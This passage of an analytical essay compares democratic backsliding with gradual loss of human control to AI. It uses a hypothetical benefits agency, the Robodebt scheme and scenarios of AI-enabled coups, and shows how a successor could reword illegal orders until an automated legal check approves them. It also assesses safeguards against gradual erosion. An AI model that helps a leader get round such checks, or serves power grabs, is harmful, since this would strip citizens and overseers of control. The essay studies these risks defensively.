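The history of backsliding supports Jedlička's view that people resist, but in Hungary and Venezuela most of the resistance failed for many years, and the most drastic tactics helped Chávez. Jedlička accepts that resistance to AI could fail too. He writes that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades and that early technical choices can become very hard to reverse. He also warns that societies may not escape this technological trap just because they escaped earlier ones.

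### A benefits agency in six steps

A hypothetical benefits agency shows which known causes of acceptance would apply to AI. The agency decides a million claims a year with 2,000 officers, who can each decide 500. Over some years, it hands six tasks to AI and lets its staff shrink as people leave.

| Task handed to AI | Immediate gain | Officers left | Share of claims they could decide without AI |
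|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | Clearer letters, sent sooner | 1,800 | 90% |
| Sorting claims by urgency | Desperate people wait less | 1,600 | 80% |
| Deciding routine claims | An answer in a day instead of eight weeks | 600 | 30% |
| Deciding appeals | An answer in a week instead of nine months | 400 | 20% |
| Auditing decisions | Checks on every file instead of 5,000 a year | 350 | 17.5% |
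| Writing the rules | Fewer contradictory rules | 300 | 15% |

Hardly anyone has a reason to oppose the first step. An officer still reads and signs every letter, and officers who use the drafts get through more work than those who don't. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people will probably compete with such teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the teams are more efficient but their work reflects different values, the values of the whole workplace can shift. The agency's letters might become a little firmer about repayment, even though an officer still signs them.

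The officers may also get used to signing drafts without reading them closely, since after a thousand good ones a close reading seems a waste of time. The evidence that citizens get used to political violations is weak, but the officers' case is more like the drift that leads to industrial accidents, where each harmless shortcut makes another more likely.

Voters often cannot tell whether a reforming leader secretly wants too much power. The agency's managers may have no secret aim to discover, because they have no plans beyond the letters. An investigation at this point would find nothing wrong, even if the agency later took all six steps.

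Sorting claims by urgency makes some people wait longer, but those people can't easily find one another. A man whose claim has dropped to the back of the queue knows only that he has waited a long time. When an election is cancelled, by contrast, everyone sees it at once and knows that others have seen it too.

The third step brings the largest gain but also makes the agency dependent on the AI. If the agency had to switch off the AI, its 600 officers could decide only 300,000 claims a year, and 700,000 people would get no answer.

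Australia tried something like this with much simpler technology. From 2015, its "Robodebt" scheme spread welfare recipients' yearly income from tax records evenly across fortnights and demanded repayment if the result did not match what they had reported. People with irregular work often owed nothing but had to prove it, sometimes with payslips from years before. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such cases a year, and the automated system could start that many in a week. Niu argues that the burden of proof silenced complaints and hid the harm from ministers until the scale of the harm forced a Royal Commission.

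This account overstates how well the system hid the problem. People noticed it early but could not make the government stop for almost three years. Newspapers were reporting many complaints by early 2017, and in rulings that year a member of the appeals tribunal found that such debts had no legal basis. The government did not challenge the rulings, so they set no precedent, and the scheme continued until the government conceded a court case in late 2019. It then agreed to repay more than A$700 million. The Royal Commission began only in 2022, after a change of government.

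By the hypothetical agency's fourth step, people are comparing AI with a worse service than the original. Faster decisions have led to more appeals, and the remaining officers need nine months to decide each one. Someone who would have refused at the outset to let AI decide appeals might reasonably want it to now, since the old agency with its 2,000 officers is no longer an option. The court in Howell, Shepsle and Wolton's model has a similar problem, because each new claim of executive power starts from the last one the court accepted.

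Handing the audits to an AI could improve them. Suppose the AI that decides claims wrongly refuses an unusual kind that makes up one in every 2,000, which affects 500 people a year. Human auditors who reread 5,000 files would come across about two or three of these refusals, probably too few to notice a pattern. An AI auditor that read every file might find nearly all 500. But if it had learned from the same past cases as the system it was checking, it might treat the refusals as correct and find none.

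Even at the sixth step, ministers can reject the rules that AI writes, and parliament can pass a law. One way to tell whether people are still in control is to ask whether carers would get more money if voters elected a party that had promised it. If they would, voters still control the agency in the way that matters most, however little they understand how it works. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that dependence on AI does not have to produce disempowerment. Disempowerment is permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. An agency whose own staff can decide only 15 percent of claims cannot credibly threaten to switch off its AI, though it may still be able to change suppliers.

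### Nobody chooses the steps

The clearest difference from backsliding is that the agency's managers never planned the whole series of changes. Haggard and Kaufman study purposeful change, and they warn writers against metaphors from nature and the passive voice, which hide the people responsible. The formal theories that Grillo and colleagues review also assume that somebody is pursuing a goal.

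Small steps are most dangerous when someone chooses their size to avoid resistance. The executive in Howell, Shepsle and Wolton's model gains full power by never asking for more than the court will accept. Nobody in the benefits agency plans its steps this way, so some will be clumsy or much too large, as Robodebt was, and will provoke the reaction that a careful autocrat avoids. There is also nobody packing the courts to prevent the damage from being repaired.

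Competition could partly replace the leader who plans the erosion. Kulveit and colleagues argue that organisations that hand work to AI get ahead of those that don't, so the process continues without anyone directing it. Competition may also be harder to defeat than a leader. Álvaro Uribe left office after a Colombian court blocked his third term, but an agency that drops an AI system after a scandal still has the same backlog and budget, and will probably buy another. Many people would sensibly give up opposing these systems if they had to win the same dispute every year.

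Party loyalty should matter less for AI, at least at first, because voters have no reason to excuse an AI-run benefits system out of loyalty to their own side. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults in September 2026. Sixty-four percent, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, said that AI was developing too quickly, and 8 percent said too slowly. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

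Such wide concern about AI is an advantage over the situation in countries like Hungary, where half the voters were content with the government for years. But large majorities of Venezuelans told pollsters they supported democracy while Chávez was weakening it. Polls that ask whether people want human control do not measure what they would give up for it, such as receiving a benefit within a day. Worried voters may also not know whom to support, since 39 percent of those polled trusted neither party to handle AI well.

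The issue may become partisan. Jedlička expects that people whose jobs depend on the AI industry could form a bloc to defend it, while workers it has displaced organise against it. If the two blocs aligned with different parties, voters might start to excuse their own party's use of AI as they excuse its other faults.

### Fewer people who can object

Voters have often removed leaders who were eroding their democracy. The political scientist Javier Corrales says in *Prof. Corrales*, an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, that an incumbent can lose even a heavily rigged election. Voters could also remove the minister responsible for the benefits agency, but the next minister would inherit the same software and 300 officers. Magyar had a similar problem with Orbán's civil service, though he could at least hope to recruit and train other people.

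Elections are also a blunt way to correct an agency. In the Netherlands, tax officials relying partly on a risk-scoring algorithm wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, but the prime minister's party came first in the election two months later. Voters had many other issues to consider, including the pandemic.

Courts may find agencies run by AI hard to supervise. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) points out that judges already struggle to review the substance of agencies' decisions, because they may lack the context to understand them. A judge who faced thousands of AI decisions might need another AI system to summarise them, and would then have to trust the summary.

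*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that AI could make agencies easier to supervise by helping citizens comment on proposed rules, claimants seek review and legislators find the decisions that deserve their attention. This seems plausible for a case like Robodebt, where a free assistant could have told people that the calculation was wrong and drafted their appeals. The benefit would be smaller if everyone used the same AI system as the agency, because the assistant might make the same mistakes.

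Hungary's reversal also depended on things other than votes. A former police captain revealed what the intelligence service had been doing, and some local entrepreneurs had enough money not to need the mayor's favour. The captain could help because the state had needed human staff, and the entrepreneurs could help because they could earn a living independently of it. AI could make both conditions rarer even if everyone kept the vote.

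Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* warns that AI could shrink the middle class, because it can replace office work more easily than manual work. An independent middle class can afford to sustain political campaigns and is harder for a government to pressure economically. The article adds that citizens can still vote for restrictions on AI and boycott companies that abuse it. Those votes would keep their legal force even if wages fell, but a boycott by people with little to spend would do a company little harm.

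### Leaders who need fewer willing officials

Backsliding is a much closer precedent when a leader deliberately uses AI to avoid depending on other people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) observes that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse. In one of its scenarios, a popular president orders AI systems for the whole executive branch that put presidential directives first and only minimally check whether they are legal. Officials resign and software takes over their work. The media protest, but the courts give way under pressure.

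Until now, leaders who eroded democracy have needed people to do the state's work. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan still needed people to run the state after he dismissed public employees en masse, and Chávez had to find loyal replacements for striking oil workers. Chávez still defeated the strike, but if machines had run the oil company, a strike would have given workers almost no leverage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that an automated army and police force that obeyed every order could secure a dictator's power by suppressing uprisings.

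These scenarios assume that AI outperforms human experts and that governments rely on it for essential work. They also assume that the systems would obey the leader rather than the law, which depends on how people design them. Forethought does not expect such loyalty by default, because designers will face pressure to make the systems follow the law. A system that followed the law might resist an illegal order better than an official who could lose their income by refusing.

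A small group might gain control without a coup. Forethought's Rose Hadshar, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, described a future in which Americans keep voting for whichever candidate offers the most generous handouts, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Voters accept this because they are getting rich. Orbán also benefited from voters' rising incomes, but he lost after growth stalled. In Hadshar's scenario growth might never stall, so voters might never have that reason to object.

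Unintended drift could also help a later autocrat. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models a government that uses AI to run its administration and then loses power to a successor who may want to abuse it. Some official actions are clearly legal, some are clearly illegal, and many are open to dispute. Before AI can approve or flag each action, the first government has to turn vague laws into fixed criteria. This makes ordinary abuses easier to catch, but the successor can study the criteria from inside the government and reword a legally doubtful order until the system approves it.

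In an ordinary bureaucracy, the successor would have to persuade many officers to bend the rules, and any of them might leak the story. Suppose the successor could instead keep rewording a doubtful order and submitting it to an automated review, and each wording had a 10 percent chance of passing. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one had passed would be 88 percent. If each attempt meant asking a different official, and each official had a 5 percent chance of telling a journalist, the chance of a leak after 20 attempts would be 64 percent. The software might record all 20 attempts, but the record would help only if someone independent of the government could read it.

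Peterson finds that once the rules deter blatant abuses, making them more uniform and easier to audit can increase the danger, because it also makes them easier to learn. Later democratic governments may struggle to undo the automation, as the benefits agency would with only 300 officers left. Audits and clear rules also protect claimants from arbitrary officials, and Peterson is not arguing against them. How much the danger should weigh against those benefits depends on how likely an autocratic successor is, which people in long-established democracies may underestimate.

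## What would make gradual erosion easier to catch and stop?

A government that can study a fixed rule can look for a way around it, whether the rule is a safeguard against backsliding or part of software that checks official orders. But some safeguards have been harder to evade than others.

### Why small violations give no warning

In 1997, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed the drift-to-danger model, in which harmless shortcuts gradually become normal practice. The model also explains why nobody notices the danger growing. A power station, for example, has several safety layers, each meant to work even if the others fail. These layers keep the mistakes staff make when cutting corners from causing accidents, so nobody sees a reason to change. Meanwhile the layers wear out, until one more small fault gets through all of them. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986,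 NASA had found damaged seals after earlier flights but kept flying because those flights had come back safely.

Abels and colleagues treat courts, parliaments, the press and unwritten political norms as the safety layers of a democracy. If an abuse of power has to get past four independent checks that each stop 90 percent of attempts, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. If two of the checks stop working, one in 100 succeeds, a hundred times as many. Yet if a government made 20 attempts, there would still be an 82 percent chance that they all failed, and anyone who judged the system by its results would think it was fine. Rasmussen considered it a major flaw that nobody watches all the layers together, and Abels and colleagues think democracies have the same flaw.

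Abels and colleagues illustrate the model with near misses in Finland, Britain, Spain, Colombia, Sri Lanka and South Korea. These cases can't test the model, partly because the researchers looked for countries that had escaped. Spain's near miss in 1981 was also an attempted military coup rather than gradual erosion. The researchers accept that the model is "not testable in itself", although it suggests hypotheses that could be tested.

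Abels and colleagues draw their remedies from behavioural science, and the evidence for them is mixed. Researchers tested 25 ways of reducing hostility between American partisans, and six had lasting effects. But reducing hostility did not seem to reduce anti-democratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence. In another experiment, state legislators made more accurate statements after a letter reminded them that fact-checkers could damage their reputations, but a later study failed to reproduce the result. Abels and colleagues conclude that such methods do little to restrain politicians who are willing to break norms, and these politicians are the main cause of the drift in their model.

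They also suggest games or virtual reality that would let citizens experience life in an autocracy, because people tend to ignore warnings that contradict their own experience. For example, about 600,000 people live in the most dangerous zone around Vesuvius, which last erupted violently in 1944, and neither experts' warnings nor offers of money have persuaded them to leave. An interactive simulation of the risks of COVID-19 persuaded more people to get vaccinated than the same information in writing. It is unknown whether simulating an autocracy would lead people to defend a court.

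### Judging many changes together

The European Union has something close to the overall monitor that Rasmussen thought was missing. Since 2020 the European Commission has reported every year on courts, corruption, the media and other checks on power in each member state, partly to prevent problems from emerging, and since 2022 it has also made recommendations. According to the Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026), member states fully or partially implemented 47 percent of the previous year's recommendations.

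*Why the EU Commission's Rule of Law Report is not working* (McCourt and Polezhaeva, 2026), written for the civil rights group Liberties, finds that governments had fully implemented only 2 percent of the recommendations and made significant progress on another 10 percent. About three-quarters of the Commission's 47 percent must therefore reflect more modest progress. And 93 percent of the recommendations had already appeared in earlier years.

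The Commission's annual report puts a country's problems in one document but makes separate recommendations about them. Liberties objects that the recommendations have no deadlines and aren't marked when ignoring them would endanger the whole system. New problems can also go without a recommendation. Liberties' *European Commission's Rule of Law Report 2025 Gap Analysis* (2025) notes that Slovakia adopted a restrictive law on civic groups that year and received no recommendation about it. The Commission's findings don't automatically affect EU funding, so a government can make a little progress each year and otherwise carry on as before. The reports seem most useful to governments that already want to improve. Hungary's new government, for example, made some progress on three recommendations within months of taking office.

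A proper cumulative review would compare a country with how it stood in a fixed starting year and assess the combined effect of all the changes since. At the end of 2011, reviewers could have asked whether a party that won an ordinary majority in Hungary would be able to govern. They could have seen from the texts of the new laws that it would struggle, without having to prove what Viktor Orbán intended. But a better review would not have been enough, because when the European Parliament objected to the overall pattern in 2013, the EU had no suitable way to act on it.

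### Lines fixed in advance

A term limit sets the day a president must leave, usually before anyone knows who will want to stay. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg et al., 2020) covers 234 incumbents in 106 countries since 2000. About a third of those who reached their limit tried to stay, and about a third of these attempts failed, so roughly two in nine of the leaders who reached the limit got past it. Some of the others would have left anyway, so the limit doesn't explain every departure.

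None of the leaders simply ignored the constitution. About two-thirds of the attempts involved amending it, and some leaders tried more than one method.

| Method | How often it failed |
|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40% |
| Writing a new constitution and restarting the count | Never |
| Having a court reinterpret the limit | Once |
| Postponing the election | About a third of the time |
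| Installing a loyal stand-in | Two-thirds of the time |

Popular resistance defeated most of the failed amendments. In Paraguay and Burkina Faso, protesters set fire to the parliament. A court's reinterpretation is harder to rally against because it can look like a technical matter. But leaders choose the method they expect to work, so those who went to court probably already controlled the judges. Only Colombia's court stopped a leader from staying in office, while courts helped in 30 percent of the successful attempts.

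Term limits also take effect late. Hungary's new eight-year limit would have removed Orbán in 2018, but his government made its biggest changes by 2012. Other rules can apply sooner. The Venice Commission, for example, has long said that governments should not change the basic rules of an election in the year before it. Citizens can easily see such a deadline, but governments can also easily plan around it. Fidesz passed its election law more than two years before the 2014 vote, and 16 months before the 2022 vote it made running separate lists harder for small parties.

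Somebody also has to check whether a government has crossed the line. In December 2025, Bright Line Watch helped launch a public forecasting contest on dozens of possible threats to American democracy, each with written criteria. Its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that 11 of the 37 events it was tracking for 2025 and 2026 had happened by August 2026. One was a senior military leader joining an election campaign soon after active duty. A former vice admiral filed to run for Congress in January 2026, but months later the human forecasters still put the chance of such an event at 7 percent. Two AI forecasting systems flagged that it had already happened. But in four other cases, at least one of these systems gave a high probability based on evidence that Bright Line Watch considered insufficient.

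### Powers that expire

An expiry clause ends a power unless somebody acts to keep it. In theory, this would help the court in Howell, Shepsle and Wolton's model. That court keeps accepting claims of executive authority because refusing one would rule out that authority in every future emergency. If the court could allow a power for six months, it would not have to make a permanent choice.

Renewal often becomes routine. A national emergency in the United States lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have kept renewing the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Requiring another body's consent to renewal helps only if that body is willing to refuse. France's parliament extended the state of emergency of November 2015 six times, and by the time it ended in 2017, parliament had written several of its powers into ordinary law. Expiry does sometimes work,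 as when some American surveillance powers lapsed in March 2020 because Congress could not agree on renewing them.

South Africa's constitution makes a state of emergency harder to renew over time. Parliament can first extend it by a simple majority, but later extensions need 60 percent. During the pandemic the government avoided this rule by using a disaster law, which let a minister extend the powers a month at a time. The government kept these powers for two years. An expiry clause therefore has to cover other laws a government could use for the same purpose.

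### Amendment rules that one victory cannot satisfy

Hungary's constitution let a party change almost anything after winning two-thirds of the seats in one election. Sweden requires parliament to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. Under such a rule, Orbán's 2011 constitution would have had to wait until after the 2014 election. Fidesz won two-thirds again that year, so the rule might only have delayed the constitution by three years. But Fidesz owed that second majority partly to the election law it had passed in the meantime, so a useful rule would have to protect the electoral system too. It would also have to protect itself from repeal, since Fidesz repealed the old four-fifths requirement with a two-thirds vote.

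Poland offers better evidence that rules making a constitution hard to amend help, because Law and Justice could not amend the constitution and had to defy the Constitutional Tribunal openly. A leader with enough popular support may still bypass such rules with a referendum, as Hugo Chávez and Rafael Correa did.

But strict amendment rules also protect damage that a government has already done. Under Sweden's rule, Péter Magyar could not have restored the power of Hungary's Constitutional Court over budgets until after the next election, due in 2030. Countries therefore gain most from strict amendment rules if they adopt them while their courts are still independent.

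### Forecasting erosion

*Varieties of Forecasts* (Morgan, Beger and Glynn 2019) describes a system V-Dem built to estimate the risk that a country will drop to a more authoritarian category within two years, for example from electoral democracy to electoral autocracy. That risk is normally about 4 percent. According to V-Dem's *V-Forecast*, the system averages three statistical models that draw on more than 400 variables. In tests on the years 2010 to 2019, given one country that went on to drop and one that did not, the system rated the first as higher risk about 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

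That score makes the system look better than it is, because such drops are rare. A second score measures roughly what share of the warnings are correct, averaged over stricter and looser settings of the alarm. The system scored 0.45, compared with 0.04 for a forecast that gives every country the same risk. Among 169 countries, about seven would normally have such a drop in two years. If the system flagged eight countries and was right about 45 percent of them, it would catch three or four of the seven and raise four or five false alarms.

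The warning may also come late. V-Dem dates the breakdown of Hungarian democracy to 2018, so a two-year forecast could have come in 2016 at the earliest, when most of the damaging laws were already in force. The models are so complex that V-Dem can't easily say which variables produced a warning, so opponents would not learn from it what to defend.

### Counterparts for AI

Kulveit and colleagues want governments and researchers to measure how much influence people still have. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of output separately from labour and capital, and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. For culture, they would track how much of popular content people still create. For politics, they would track how complex laws have become, how much AI does in courts and security forces, and how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

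The history of backsliding supports measuring against a fixed starting point, because changes that look defensible one by one can add up. It also suggests that the last of these measures matters most, because a country can keep its courts and elections after they stop restraining anyone.

Measuring what people could still do without AI would also help. In the earlier example of a benefits agency, the share of claims that officers could decide by themselves fell from 90 percent after the first step to 15 percent after the sixth. A rule against losing more than 15 points in one step would have blocked only the automation of routine claims, which took away 50 points. The managers could have avoided this limit by automating those claims in five smaller steps. A rule that the share must stay at or above 50 percent would have stopped them however many steps they used.

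Expiry clauses alone work less well for AI. If the agency's AI contract lapsed every year but only 300 officers remained, ministers would have to renew it. Amendment rules mainly guard against a party that wants to entrench itself, and most agencies that adopt AI don't want to do that. The case for requiring broad consent is stronger where a later autocrat could misuse the system, as with automated police.

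Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI's ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to subsidise human work. Their case for these limits rests mostly on grounds other than democratic backsliding. The ownership restriction and the tax depend on their argument that states look after the people they need, and backsliding provides little evidence for or against it. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be temporary, because firms gain more from evading a limit when it costs them more money.

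### How sensitive should the alarms be?

Abels and colleagues recommend calling out every violation, because nobody can tell which one will cause a democracy to break down. But warning too often wastes effort and leads people to ignore the warnings. In Miller's model, citizens who are too quick to protest can even make leaders more likely to cheat.

Experts raise too many alarms. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little checked political scientists' predictions about 69 possible events that would be bad for American democracy. On average they gave these events a 45 percent chance, and 22 percent happened. Combining the forecasts made them more useful. Only one of the 40 events with a median forecast below 50 percent happened, compared with 13 of the 16 with a median above 75 percent. The totals imply that only about one of the 13 events in between happened,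 so a median of 60 percent was usually a false alarm. These are small numbers from one country, and experts elsewhere may be less pessimistic.

The right threshold also depends on the response an alarm triggers. Suppose an alarm is right 45 percent of the time, like V-Dem's in the illustration above. In the earlier example of a government that may be planning six harmful steps, forceful resistance is worthwhile only before the first step, when it requires people to be 42 percent sure. The milder response, with a fifth of the loss and half the chance of success, is worthwhile up to the third step. A fairly unreliable alarm can therefore justify demanding reasons, recording votes or delaying a bill for a few months. Suspending a country's funding or trying to ban a party needs much better evidence, as the failed case against Turkey's AKP suggests.

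False alarms about AI would also do harm. If the benefits agency paused for six months before automating routine claims, hundreds of thousands of people could wait eight weeks for an answer that might have taken a day. Keeping a reserve of staff would avoid that delay. To be able to decide half of all claims without AI, the agency would need 1,000 officers, 400 more than it had after automating routine claims. It would have to keep paying their salaries, but it could use AI without having to predict when it might need to stop.
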